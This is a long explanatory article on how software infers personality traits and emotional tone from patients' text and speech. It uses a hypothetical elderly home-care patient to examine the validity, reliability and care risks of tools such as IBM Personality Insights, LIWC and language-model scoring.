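# Inferring personality and emotional state from patients' text and speech: accuracy, validity and privacy

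## What do the tools claim to infer?

Automated personality and emotion inference uses software to estimate a person's psychological characteristics from their writing or recorded speech. The software returns numbers or labels, such as a score for extraversion or the word "sad". Psychologists usually get such scores from questionnaires. By 2017 IBM was selling an automated alternative to businesses, and *Tones and traits* (Gain and Hotti, 2017) listed health uses for it, including matching patients with similar doctors and predicting postpartum depression from social media.

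A hypothetical woman of 82 lives alone and has a nurse in twice a week. Between visits she messages her care agency through an app, and someone from the agency phones her every Friday. The agency passes the messages and the call to an analysis service, which returns a profile: openness at the 35th percentile, neuroticism at the 88th, a strong need for "stability", a high value on "tradition" and, for Friday's call, the mood label "sad". The parts of this profile resemble things that companies have sold. IBM's Personality Insights returned personality, needs and values scores for texts of 600 words or more. JubileeTV, which runs video calls through older people's televisions, now offers families scores for mood, stress and energy after a call, according to Wright's *Your Parent Seems Fine* on the company's site. The analysis works from about 40 seconds of speech, according to HLTH's *Canary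 Speech, JubileeTV Partner to Embed AI Voice Biomarkers in At-Home Care* (2026).

The percentiles are ranks within a comparison group. According to IBM's documentation, an author at the 60th percentile for openness is more open than 59 percent of the population. Neuroticism at the 88th percentile therefore places the woman above 87 percent of some comparison group, but doesn't measure how anxious she is in absolute terms. Her percentile can change if the comparison group is younger or more talkative, even if she stays the same.

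### Traits, needs, values and tone

Commercial services have returned four kinds of output. The labels below are the ones IBM used, as Gain and Hotti list them.

| Output | What it purports to describe | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Big Five traits | Lasting tendencies in how a person thinks, feels and acts | Openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism (IBM's "emotional range") |
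| Needs | What a person wants from products | Challenge, closeness, curiosity, excitement, harmony, ideal, liberty, love, practicality, self-expression, stability, structure |
| Values | What guides a person's choices | Conservation (also "tradition"), openness to change, hedonism, self-enhancement, self-transcendence |
| Emotional tone | The emotion a passage appears to express, which may differ from what the person feels | Anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness |

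The Big Five are the personality traits researchers use most. Openness is readiness for varied experiences. Conscientiousness is the tendency to be organised and thoughtful, extraversion the tendency to seek stimulation in company, and agreeableness the tendency to be compassionate and cooperative. Neuroticism is how strongly a person reacts emotionally to events around them.

Audiense, a marketing software company, explains the needs model as a description of which aspects of a product will appeal to the person who wrote the text. A home care nurse, however, would take "needs" to mean help with washing or medication. The definitions that Gain and Hotti collected are similar to Audiense's explanation. The definition of "love" mentions enjoying social contact and adds that "Any brand that is involved in bringing people together taps this need". "Liberty" includes a desire for fashion. A high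 score for "stability" means that the patient probably likes the tried and tested, and is unrelated to physical steadiness.

The other distinction that matters throughout is between a trait, which is a lasting tendency, and a state, which is how someone is at a given moment. A placid person, for example, can be frightened on the morning of an operation. Commercial descriptions often mix the two. IBM's tone service reported the Big Five personality traits as "social tones" of a document, next to anger and joy, and a directory listing for the language analysis company Receptiviti advertises scores on five "personality traits/states".

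A study of veterans' writing illustrates the confusion. In *Natural Language Processing Tools for Assessing Progress and Outcome*, Norman, Govindjee and colleagues (2020) used IBM's tools to compare texts from the beginning and end of two online group programmes, one lasting 14 weeks and the other 8. Among nine combat veterans, the conscientiousness score fell by 2.83 on Cohen's d, which expresses a change in standard deviations (0.8 counts as large). Extraversion rose by 1.52 in that group and fell by 1.58 among the six women in the other. Norman and colleagues took these shifts as a sign that such tools can track personal change, but lasting tendencies should not change that much in three months. A more ordinary explanation is that people wrote about different things, in a different mood, at the end of a course than at the start. The study cannot rule this out because it had no comparison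 group.

The software can also produce a personality profile from impersonal text. When Gain and Hotti gave IBM's service a web page from a technical standard for corporate IT systems, it returned a personality summary that included the adjectives "shrewd" and "critical".

### What researchers check the scores against

Checking whether a score is right requires another measure of the person's personality, and each available measure has its own faults.

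Self-report is the usual standard. The person rates statements such as "Don't talk a lot" on a scale from very inaccurate to very accurate, and the researcher adds up the answers. But the psychologist Simine Vazire points out in the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010) that strong motives distort how people see themselves, and not always in a flattering way. The person must also be able to read the items and to remember and report how they usually behave, which limits the use of questionnaires with home care patients who have dementia.

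Ratings by people who know the person avoid some of this. Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, argue from three meta-analyses that psychology has badly underused them. *Personality and Meat Consumption Among Romantic Partners in Daily Life* describes self-reports as capturing identity and other people's reports as capturing reputation. Vazire compared 165 volunteers' ratings of themselves with ratings by their friends and by strangers. As Science 2.0 reported the results, people were the better judges of their own anxiety, friends were better on intelligence and creativity, and strangers judged extraversion as well as anyone. So a daughter's opinion is a weak check on a neuroticism score and a stronger one on traits that people like to flatter themselves about. Close others also tend to rate generously, according to Vazire's account for the Association for Psychological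 Science, although their ratings still track real differences.

Developers can get training data cheaply by paying strangers to listen to clips and rate the speakers' personalities. Al Hammadi, in a thesis on speech and personality, objects that data labelled this way record perceived personality, the impression a voice makes on someone who has never met the speaker. If listeners hear a slow, hoarse voice as unfriendly, software trained on their ratings will learn to score slow, hoarse voices as disagreeable. It will then look accurate when developers test it against more ratings by strangers.

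In a clinical interview, a trained judge can ask follow-up questions, but the judgment depends on whose account the interviewer hears. Anyone who calls the interview a gold standard therefore has to specify who was interviewed. *Borderline features are associated with inaccurate trait self-estimations* describes a study in which interviews with patients led to a diagnosis of borderline personality disorder in 9.1% of cases, while interviews with people who knew the patients led to it in 27.3%. In *Assessment of ICD-11 Personality Disorder Severity in Forensic Patients*, experts' interview ratings of 26 patients had no detectable association with informants' ratings. Those 26 patients are a tiny and unusual sample, and clinical interviews of this type assess disorder more than ordinary differences in temperament.

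The standards are still useful, but a vendor's claim that a tool is "accurate" is incomplete until the vendor names the standard. When a tool and a questionnaire disagree, errors in the questionnaire may explain part of the difference.

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists run several checks on a questionnaire before publishing it. Low, Mair and colleagues (2026) complain in *Text Psychometrics* that most studies of text-scoring software check only whether its scores agree with labels assigned by people.

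Reliability is how far a measure gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions. Testing the reliability of a questionnaire means giving it to the same people again some weeks later. For a language model, it also means running the same transcript twice or slightly rewording the instructions, since small changes in wording can change the output considerably. A trait score should hold steady from one week to the next, but a mood score should change as the person's mood does. The reliability needed also depends on how the score will be used. *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) cites a textbook rule that 0.80 is enough for comparing groups, but that decisions about individuals need at least 0.90 and preferably 0.95.

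A measure is valid if it captures what it is named for. Convergent validity is agreement with other accepted measures of the same thing. For example, an extraversion score from text should rise and fall with scores on an extraversion questionnaire. Discriminant validity is evidence that the score does not merely track something else. A "neuroticism" score that mostly reflects how often a patient mentions pain would lack discriminant validity, even if it agreed closely with other measures of neuroticism.

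*Reliability and validity analysis of personality assessment model based on gait video* compared trait scores computed from videos of people walking with scores from a standard questionnaire. The two methods correlated at 0.41 for agreeableness, which is decent convergence. But the video score for neuroticism correlated with questionnaire agreeableness at -0.34, nearly as strongly in the opposite direction. The video-based measure was therefore only partly specific to agreeableness. Some of the overlap between the two traits is also in the questionnaire, where they correlated at -0.68.

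Predicting later outcomes is the test closest to practical use. Low and colleagues used the early parts of crisis counselling conversations by text message to predict whether the counsellor would end up calling for an emergency intervention. They stress that a formula has not predicted anything until it works on people whose data were not used to build it, a point psychologists often blur. *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring* found that a chatbot's personality scores were less affected than questionnaire scores by people presenting themselves favourably, but predicted outcomes less well.

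A tool can give consistent results without measuring what it claims to measure. A program that turned the number of letters in a patient's surname into an extraversion score would return the same score every time, but the score would be worthless. Rhea and colleagues mention a real system with a similar problem, an automated phone interview that gave high marks for English competency to candidates who were speaking German or Chinese.

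Language models can show the same pattern in subtler form. In *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models interview transcripts from 518 US adults who had also completed a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. The models scored each person zero-shot (without training on examples of the task). When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini scored a subsample of 50 people three times, its conscientiousness scores were perfectly consistent, with a reliability of 1.00. But their correlation with people's own answers was 0.25, the highest for any trait and any model in the study.

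The weak result is partly due to the method. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, a follow-up on the same interviews, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the cases and tested it on the rest. The correlation for conscientiousness reached 0.72 in the better of two runs. That is a large increase, but the interviews came from five quite different groups, including firefighters, first-year students and people with multiple sclerosis. If the groups differ in their average scores, a model trained on such a mixture can gain accuracy by recognising which group a speaker belongs to, which a test of discriminant validity would detect.

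### How to read a correlation

Most of the evidence on these tools comes as a correlation, written r, which ranges from -1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. An r of 0 means the tool's scores have no straight-line relationship with the questionnaire scores, and an r of 1 means the two rise together in an exact straight line.

Intermediate correlations are easy to overrate. At r = 0.33, the tool's scores account for only about 11% of the variation in questionnaire scores (r² ≈ 0.11). If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution and the tool is used only to classify people as above or below the median, the share it classifies correctly is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with the arcsine in radians. For r = 0.33, that is about 61%, compared with 50% for guessing at random.

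| r | r squared | Correct "above or below the median" calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 53% |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 58% |
| 0.33 | 0.11 | 61% |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 67% |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 75% |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 86% |

Extreme scores are somewhat more informative than this, but less than they look. If a tool with r = 0.33 puts a patient at the 90th percentile for neuroticism, the best guess for her questionnaire result, on the same assumptions, is only about the 66th percentile. There is roughly a one in three chance that her result is below the median.

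If a tool rated everyone a full point too high, that would not lower its correlation (r) with the actual scores. Studies therefore also report the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between predicted and actual scores. A tool can keep this error low by giving everyone a middling score. In the 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues, the model DeepSeek had the smallest errors on several questionnaire items, but its correlations on them were close to zero, so its predictions barely distinguished one person from another.

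### Why errors matter more in care

For a marketer, 61% can be excellent. A company that sends two versions of an advertisement to a million people earns money on any improvement over chance, and the people it misjudges see a slightly less appealing advert. A care agency is making decisions about one patient, so its mistakes don't average out. If the profile wrongly marks her as highly neurotic, a nurse may attribute new chest pain to temperament. She may also miss a visit she needs if the mood label wrongly comes back as calm. The label can stay in her record for years, where the next nurse will read it without knowing that it came from a weak correlation. Low and colleagues make the general point that an acceptable error rate depends on what people will do with the result, so even an imprecise flag can be worth having if it only triggers a friendly follow-up call. Using the same flag to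 cut someone's visits would be indefensible.

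## How is a score computed from text or speech?

Developers can compute a neuroticism score, like the one in the hypothetical patient's profile, from text in four ways. The oldest is to count words from a list. The later ones are to average numerical representations of words, to retrain a language model on labelled texts, and to ask a general-purpose language model for a score. With speech, developers can transcribe the words and score the transcript in any of these ways, or they can measure the sound itself.

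### Counting words

Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), the best-known word-counting program, has a dictionary that sorts words into categories such as negative emotion, family and first-person pronouns. The program counts the words in each category and divides each count by the length of the text. To get a trait score, a developer multiplies each rate by a weight and adds up the results. The weights come from studies in which people both supplied texts and filled in questionnaires. In such studies, neurotic people tended to use negative emotion words more often, and extraverted people tended to use positive ones more often, according to P: The Online Newsletter for Personality Science.

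Suppose the patient sends her agency the message below. It is an invented illustration, as are the word lists and weights that follow.

> The nurse came late and I was worried. My hip hurts and I slept badly. My daughter rang on Sunday, which was lovely, and we laughed about the dog. I am scared of falling on the stairs. Please tell me who is coming on Friday. Thank you, you are kind.

The message has exactly 50 words, so each word makes up 2% of it.

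| Category | Words in the message | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | worried, hurts, badly, scared | 4 | 8% |
| Positive emotion | lovely, laughed, thank, kind | 4 | 8% |
| First person singular | I (three times), my (twice), me | 6 | 12% |

A formula for neuroticism on a scale from 1 to 5 might be:

Neuroticism = 2.0 + (0.15 × negative rate) + (0.05 × first-person rate) − (0.05 × positive rate)

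With the rates in percent, that gives 2.0 + 1.2 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 3.4, a little above the middle of the scale.

Two of the four negative words describe a sore hip and a bad night, and replacing them with neutral words would lower the score to 2.8. The formula assumes that emotional words reflect temperament, and that assumption is weakest for people who are ill. Counting also ignores context, so "worried" counts as negative in "I am not worried" and "kind" counts as positive in "what kind of tablets". "Falling", probably the word that matters most to the nurse, is not scored because it is on none of the lists.

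These problems are worse in short texts. One extra negative word raises the score by 0.3 in a 50-word message, but by 0.025 in a 600-word text.

### Word vectors and regression

A fixed dictionary also misses many of the words people use. In *25 Tweets to Know You*, Arnoux, Xu and colleagues (2017) at IBM compared scoring methods on Twitter posts. LIWC's dictionary covered 62% of the words, while their own method covered 92%. Hickman, Tay and Woo (2019) report in *Validity Evidence for Off-the-Shelf Language-Based Personality Assessment Using Video Interviews* that IBM's Personality Insights originally used elements of LIWC and later switched to an "open vocabulary" approach, which finds associations between traits and whatever words people use.

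The newer approach relies on GloVe (Global Vectors), which represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector. An algorithm computes the vectors from how often words occur near each other in a huge body of text. "Nurse" and "doctor" have similar vectors because they occur near similar words. Arnoux and colleagues chose a version with 200 numbers per word, computed from two billion tweets.

To score a person, the software strips out links, hashtags, numbers and punctuation, looks up the vector for each remaining word and averages them. The whole of someone's writing is now a single list of 200 numbers. The next step is regression, which means fitting a formula to people whose questionnaire scores the developers already have. Arnoux and colleagues used Gaussian process regression, with a separate model for each trait. Its predictions take this form:

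Predicted score = m + w₁(y₁ − m) + w₂(y₂ − m) + … + wₙ(yₙ − m)

Here m is the average questionnaire score in the training group, and y₁ to yₙ are the scores of its n members. Each member's weight w depends mainly on how closely their average vector resembles the new person's. Someone who writes like the anxious members of the group therefore gets a high neuroticism score. With the usual measures of similarity, someone whose writing is unlike any member's gets a score close to m.

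The score therefore depends heavily on whose writing the model was built on. Arnoux and colleagues used advertisements to recruit 1,323 Twitter users, who completed a 50-item Big Five questionnaire. About 70% were under 25, and only 3%, or roughly 40 people, were over 54. A model built on this group contains almost no information about how an anxious woman of 82 writes, so it scores her largely by how closely her writing resembles that of teenagers and students.

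Averaging also discards word order. "I am not scared of the nurse, only of the stairs" and "I am not scared of the stairs, only of the nurse" have identical averages, though a care agency should respond to them very differently. Word vectors also encode stereotypes. In *Word Embeddings (Also) Encode Human Personality Stereotypes*, Agarwal, Durupınar and colleagues collected people's guesses about the personality of someone known only by occupation, nationality or a similar description, and found the same stereotypes in word vectors. Mentioning an old job could therefore change a patient's score.

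Sources differ on how much text is needed. The 25 tweets in the title of Arnoux and colleagues' paper come to about 375 words by their conversion. IBM (2018) set a minimum of 600 words in its code documentation, recommended at least 1,200, and stated that accuracy levels off at about 3,000. The patient would have to send 24 messages of 50 words to reach 1,200. If that takes her three months, the text will mix good weeks with bad ones, so it can be used to measure a trait but not a mood.

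A score describes the patient only if the words are the patient's own. If a patient's daughter types her messages, the score describes the daughter or a blend of the two. Hickman and colleagues asked people to talk on video about something personal, and had to discard two recordings because the speakers were reading aloud from a website.

### Fine-tuned language models

BERT, which Google released in 2018, and its successor RoBERTa are language models that compute a new vector for a word each time it appears, using the words on both sides of it. "Kind" gets one vector in "you are kind" and another in "what kind of tablets". Developers first train such a model on a very large collection of general text. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of texts labelled with what it should predict.

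Saeteros, Gallardo-Pujol and Ortiz-Martínez (2025), in *Text speaks louder*, fine-tuned both models using 2,479 student essays from 1997 to 2004. The students had written for 20 minutes about whatever came to mind and had also completed a Big Five questionnaire. For each trait, a model takes a piece of text and outputs a probability that the writer has the trait. The training algorithm compares this output with the label, adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce the error, and moves on to the next piece. Saeteros and colleagues ran the training texts through each model five times, kept the version that did best on a separate validation set, and tested it on the 10% of the data they had held back.

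The yes-or-no labels in this dataset come from continuous questionnaire scores, so two students with nearly equal scores can get opposite labels. An output of 0.9 for extraversion is the model's estimate of the chance that the writer belongs in the "yes" group, not a measure of how extraverted the writer is.

Long texts also cause problems, because these models typically accept only about 512 words at once. Saeteros and colleagues therefore cut the essays into fragments of 256 words. Each fragment carries the author's label, whether or not it reveals anything about the author.

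A fine-tuned model can also learn the habits of one group of writers. Saeteros and colleagues separately calculated which words in the essays were most typical of each trait. "Sorority" ranked first for extraversion. "Squirrel" was among the words most typical of students low in conscientiousness, which looks like noise. "Home" was the strongest sign of low openness. A model trained on these essays may well learn that association, and could then underestimate the openness of people who receive care at home, because they often write about home.

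Their other dataset had a cruder fault, because a model could do well by finding where people stated their own personality type. It contained posts by 8,600 members of an online personality forum, each labelled with one of the 16 types of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a popular questionnaire of doubtful validity. Many members discussed their own type, and the words that best separated the types were type names such as "INFP". Saeteros and colleagues masked the type names, about 1.6% of all words, to measure how much the models depended on them.

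### Asking a general language model

Large language models have made it possible to skip the training data altogether. In zero-shot scoring, a developer sends the text to a general model with written instructions. A simple prompt might be:

> Read the message below and rate its author from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Base each rating only on the message. If it contains no evidence about a trait, write "no evidence". Return one line per trait.

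Given the patient's message, the model generates its answer one piece of text at a time, as it would for any other request. Nobody has fitted the scores to questionnaire results, so the method assumes that the model's general training, which includes textbooks, novels and online discussions of personality, is a good enough guide to how real people answer a questionnaire.

The wording of a prompt affects what a score means. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) published the prompts they used on interview transcripts with three models (GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.3 70B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1). In one prompt, they told the model to act as a clinical psychologist and rate the speaker on ten questionnaire items, such as "tends to be lazy". They defined a score of 3 as "Neutral or unclear", so a reader cannot tell from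 a 3 whether the speaker seemed average or the transcript had no bearing on the item.

Zhu and colleagues also compared plain zero-shot prompts with "chain-of-thought" prompts, which instruct the model to reason in steps before it answers. They found little benefit from the reasoning. But the two templates they printed for Big Five scores contain the same three reasoning steps, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps.

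The study also tested text length by giving a small OpenAI model the first 100 words of each interview, the first 1,000 words, or the whole transcript, which averaged 2,955 words. Scores from 100 words were almost unrelated to people's own answers, and scores from 1,000 words matched them best. A single message from the patient is half as long as the shortest of these texts, but a language model will usually still return five scores that look reliable.

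### From raw score to percentile

A raw score means little until someone compares it with other people's. IBM's service returned percentiles by default and supplied raw scores only on request. To produce a percentile, a vendor scores a reference group and works out what share of the group falls below the new person. If the group's scores follow a normal distribution, the calculation is:

Percentile = 100 × Φ((x − μ) / σ)

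Here x is the person's raw score, μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value.

The invented message scored 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Twitter users in the study by Arnoux and colleagues had a mean neuroticism score of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.19. Compared with that group, the patient is 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, at the 80th percentile. If a group of home care patients had a mean of 0.55 and the same standard deviation, the same message would put her at the 60th percentile of that group.

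The same raw score can also mean very different things on different traits. The table uses the means and standard deviations of the same Twitter users and assumes normal distributions.

| Trait | Mean | Standard deviation | Percentile of a raw score of 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.76 | 0.12 | 50th |
| Agreeableness | 0.72 | 0.13 | 62nd |
| Conscientiousness | 0.59 | 0.15 | 87th |
| Extraversion | 0.54 | 0.18 | 89th |
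| Neuroticism | 0.44 | 0.19 | 95th |

A person at the 90th percentile for extraversion scored higher than about 90% of the comparison group. This doesn't mean that she is "90% extraverted" or that there is a 90% chance she is an extravert. Her score may even be close to the average, because a regression model that gets little information from people's texts gives them all scores near the average.

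Hickman and colleagues used IBM's service to score transcripts from 166 people. The extraversion scores had a mean of 4.03 and a standard deviation of 0.27, while the participants' own questionnaire scores had a mean of 4.04 and a standard deviation of 1.27. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, a score of 4.38 is at about the 90th percentile of the software's scores but only around the 60th percentile of the questionnaire scores. Converting to percentiles spreads predictions that are close to the mean across the whole range from 0 to 100, so small differences in wording can look like large differences in personality.

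Questionnaire designers have long known that choosing a reference group is a problem. The International Personality Item Pool is a public collection of questionnaire items. Its guidance is to compare people with a sample that is usually of the same sex and a particular age range. Anyone within half a standard deviation of the mean counts as average, which covers about 38% of people. The guidance also includes a warning against sorting people into types such as "introvert" and "extravert".

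Some vendors let customers choose which norms a text is scored against. In an example from the documentation of Receptiviti, whose products include LIWC, the same text scores 19.7 for sociability against norms for written language and 15.6 against norms for speech. Customers can also build norms from their own texts. A care agency with enough text from enough patients could use such norms to compare patients with each other.

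### Learning emotional tone from annotators

For emotional tone, developers usually train a classifier on many thousands of sentences that paid annotators have labelled. Suppose five annotators read "Please tell me who is coming on Friday", and three label it "neutral", one "fear" and one "anger". The developer may keep only the majority label or train on the shares (0.6, 0.2 and 0.2).

The classifier, often a fine-tuned BERT-type model, computes a probability for each emotion. During training, the usual penalty for a sentence is −ln(p), where p is the probability the classifier assigned to the annotators' label. This penalty is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. The training algorithm adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty, so the model learns to reproduce the annotators' choices.

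A score of 0.8 for sadness is therefore, at best, an 80% chance that annotators would call the passage sad. It doesn't measure how sad the writer is. Gain and Hotti describe the scores of IBM's Tone Analyzer, which were given for both whole documents and single sentences, as probabilities of this sort. The approach assumes that strangers can recognise a writer's emotion from a sentence out of context. The patient may have asked about Friday because she is frightened of a particular carer, or because she wants to bake a cake. The annotators couldn't tell which, and the classifier learned only from their labels.

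### Speech: the words

The simplest way to score speech is to turn it into text first. Hickman and colleagues did this with videos that averaged 3 minutes 10 seconds, using Google's speech recognition service to transcribe them and IBM's service to score the transcripts. At a typical 150 words a minute, such a video yields about 475 words, fewer than IBM's stated minimum of 600. IBM's service returned no scores for 11 of the 177 transcripts. The 40 seconds of speech that the JubileeTV analysis needs would contain about 100 words, so a product like that could infer little from the words alone.

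A score computed from a transcript also depends on how the speech was transcribed. The software must separate the patient from the agency worker on the line, or the patient's score will include the worker's cheerful small talk. It must also get the words right, which it does less well for some groups of speakers than for others. Finally, it must treat hesitations as the scoring method requires. The 2001 LIWC manual has separate sections on nonfluencies, fillers and transcribers' comments because the program counts words and phrases such as "um" and "you know", but many automatic transcripts leave them out. Zhu and colleagues cut repeated words and filler phrases from their transcripts before scoring, which may have removed signs of nervousness.

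### Speech: the sound

The other approach ignores what the patient says and measures how she sounds. Software divides the recording into overlapping slices of roughly 25 milliseconds and measures several properties of each:

- Pitch is the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, in cycles per second (hertz).
- Loudness is the strength of the signal.
- Pauses are stretches without speech. If 14 of 40 seconds are silent, the pause share is 35%.
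- Voice quality covers roughness and breathiness. Two common measures are jitter (small irregularities in the timing of the vibrations) and shimmer (small irregularities in their strength).

The software then summarises the slices, for example by calculating the average pitch and how much the pitch varies, and feeds the summaries into a regression or classifier. The rest of the procedure is the same as for text, with training labels from questionnaires, diagnoses or listeners.

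A cold, loose dentures, a new drug or a television in the background can all change how a recording sounds, but this method assumes that the differences come from the speaker's mood or personality. Many phones also adjust the volume automatically, which flattens differences in loudness. Traditional phone lines cut off sound below about 300 hertz, and even a woman's pitch is usually lower than that, so the software has to reconstruct it from the higher overtones.

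Since about 2020, developers have increasingly let models learn their own audio features. Wav2vec 2.0, from researchers at Facebook, trains on unlabelled speech. The algorithm hides short stretches of a recording, and the model learns to pick the missing piece out of several candidates. The trained model produces a vector for every 20 milliseconds of sound. Developers can average these vectors and fit a classifier to the result, much as IBM did with words. The features capture more than pitch and loudness do, but they have no names, so a nurse who asks why a recording was labelled "sad" can't get an answer like "long pauses".

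Newer general-purpose models take audio directly, as OpenAI's GPT-4o did in 2024. One part of the system converts the sound into a series of vectors, which the language model processes together with the written instructions. A developer can attach Friday's call to a prompt like the one above and ask for a mood. The answer can then reflect the flat voice in which someone says "I'm fine", which a transcript leaves out. But it is harder to tell whether the words or the sound produced the answer, and the model's own explanation may be wrong. A developer can check by having an actor read out the patient's words and scoring the new recording. If the mood label stays the same, the words probably produced it, and if it changes, the voice or the recording conditions probably did.

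## Are commercial personality services valid?

Much of the independent evidence on commercial personality services concerns IBM Watson Personality Insights, which IBM withdrew in 2021. The companies that have since tried to attract its customers publish fewer accuracy figures on their own websites, so the evidence on IBM's service is still the best place to start.

### What IBM sold and what it claimed

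Personality Insights returned a percentile for each of the Big Five and for six narrower facets of each trait, along with the needs and values described earlier. It could also estimate which products the writer would prefer. IBM's *Class PersonalityInsightsV3*, a reference page for programmers, lists emails, text messages, tweets and forum posts as suitable input.

IBM switched away from LIWC's dictionary in December 2016, according to Calefato and Lanubile's *Using Personality Detection Tools for Software Engineering Research* (2021). *Watson Personality Insights*, a page of technical links for users, lists the study by Arnoux and colleagues as the science behind the service.

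According to Hickman and colleagues, IBM claimed that its scores for English text had an average correlation of 0.33 with questionnaire scores across the five traits, and a mean absolute error of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. IBM did not publish figures for each trait, but Arnoux and colleagues reported the same average correlation, with a range from 0.25 for extraversion to 0.42 for neuroticism.

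The people in that study had posted an average of 1,020 tweets each, or roughly 15,000 words at 15 words a tweet. Accuracy drops with less text. Hickman and colleagues give an average correlation of 0.21 at 600 words, levelling off at 0.26 at 3,000 words. It isn't clear how the 0.26 fits with the 0.33, but the lower figures are more relevant to a patient who sends short messages. At r = 0.21, the service would place about 57% of people on the correct side of the median.

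The published minimum amount of text also varies widely. *Incorporating Emotion and Personality-Based Analysis in User-Centered Modelling* (2016) gives the usual minimum as more than 3,000 words, and IBM later set it at 600. *Don't you tweet me badly*, a study of how anxiety spreads between leaders and followers on Twitter, gives it as 100.

IBM stopped customers from creating new instances of the service on 1 December 2020. It supported existing instances until 1 December 2021, when it planned to delete any that remained. Its notice offers no direct replacement, but suggests a different IBM product that extracts features such as keywords, sentiment and emotion from text, though not personality traits. When Jones (2020) asked on IBM's community forum what would happen to the service, in *Watson PI Deprecated*, Sean Sodha, apparently replying for the company, wrote that IBM was retiring it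 because it had been "a frozen service for several years". Neither the notice nor the reply mentions accuracy.

### What an error of 0.12 means

*Don't you tweet me badly* restates IBM's second figure as an "error rate of ca. 12%". The figure is an average distance, equal to about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, but a reader could easily take "error rate" to mean that the service is right 88% of the time.

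Whether that is a small distance depends on how much people differ in the first place. If questionnaire scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average distance from the mean is:

σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 × σ

When scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, a program that ignored the text and gave everyone the average score would have an error of 0.12, the same as IBM advertised.

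The value of 0.15 is realistic. The five standard deviations that Arnoux and colleagues found, listed earlier, average 0.154. Giving everyone the average would produce a mean error of 0.123. A tool that does use the text can reduce this, at best, by a factor of √(1 − r²):

| Correlation with questionnaire scores | Lowest likely mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| 0 (everyone gets the average) | 0.123 |
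| 0.33 | 0.116 |
| 0.50 | 0.106 |
| 0.70 | 0.088 |
| 0.90 | 0.054 |

IBM's error of 0.12 is consistent with its correlation of 0.33, but only the correlation is informative. One would expect the same error from a tool with a correlation of zero.

### Tests outside Twitter

Two teams compared IBM's scores with people's own questionnaire answers using material other than tweets.

Hickman and colleagues used the 177 personal videos described earlier, and IBM's service scored 166 of them. The speakers, who earned $2 each, completed a 60-item questionnaire. Three doctoral students in organisational psychology also watched each video and rated the speaker, so the software can be checked against both the questionnaire and the students' ratings.

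Calefato and Lanubile invited 1,000 open-source software developers to take a 20-item questionnaire and got 50 usable responses. They then ran IBM's service and three other tools on the developers' emails to public mailing lists. After cleaning, the emails averaged 1,111 words per person.

The table sets these results beside those from IBM's own research.

| Trait | Arnoux and colleagues: tweets, self-report | Hickman and colleagues: videos, self-report | Hickman and colleagues: videos, observers | Calefato and Lanubile: emails, self-report |
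|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.07 | -0.16 |
| Openness | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.08 | -0.05 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Agreeableness | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Neuroticism | 0.42 | -0.20 | -0.41 | -0.07 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.05 | -0.01 | -0.05 |

In the video study, the results for openness and agreeableness are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are very weak. A correlation of 0.18 accounts for about 3% of the variation in people's own answers. Extraversion and conscientiousness scores were practically unrelated to either standard. Hickman and colleagues give the average correlation with self-report as 0.13, but they ignore the minus sign on neuroticism. Including it lowers the average to 0.05.

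The human observers didn't do very well either. Their combined ratings correlated with self-report at 0.22 for extraversion, 0.12 for openness, 0.07 for conscientiousness, 0.15 for agreeableness and 0.31 for neuroticism. IBM's service slightly beat them on openness and agreeableness. Three minutes of talk from a stranger may not contain much information about personality, in which case no software could have scored highly on this test.

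That excuse doesn't apply to neuroticism, where the service's scores ran in the wrong direction. People it scored as more neurotic tended to describe themselves as calmer, and the observers saw them as calmer still. The service also gave men higher neuroticism scores than women, although the women rated themselves higher than the men did. If the hypothetical patient's score at the 88th percentile had come from this test, the best guess would be that observers would rate her neuroticism in the bottom third.

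The scores also failed a check of discriminant validity. On the questionnaire, neurotic people tended to be less conscientious (r = -0.51) and less extraverted (r = -0.32), which is the usual pattern. In IBM's scores, neuroticism rose with conscientiousness (0.70) and with extraversion (0.54). These results make the neuroticism scale seem reversed. Hickman and colleagues suspected that they had misread it and reread the documentation several times, but IBM clearly defined a high score as more stress, anger or depression.

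They then asked IBM how the five trait scores correlated with each other in its own validation studies, and IBM declined to say. It acknowledged that neuroticism scores sometimes did not correlate with the others as expected, and it planned to correct this in an update. According to the November 2020 forum reply, the service had been frozen for years, so the correction may never have been released.

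IBM built the model from tweets but marketed the service for other kinds of text too, and listed email as suitable. The developers' emails met IBM's minimum of 600 words, but the correlations were no better for them than for the transcripts. IBM could fairly object to the test on transcripts, because they were short and transcribed speech is a different kind of text from tweets.

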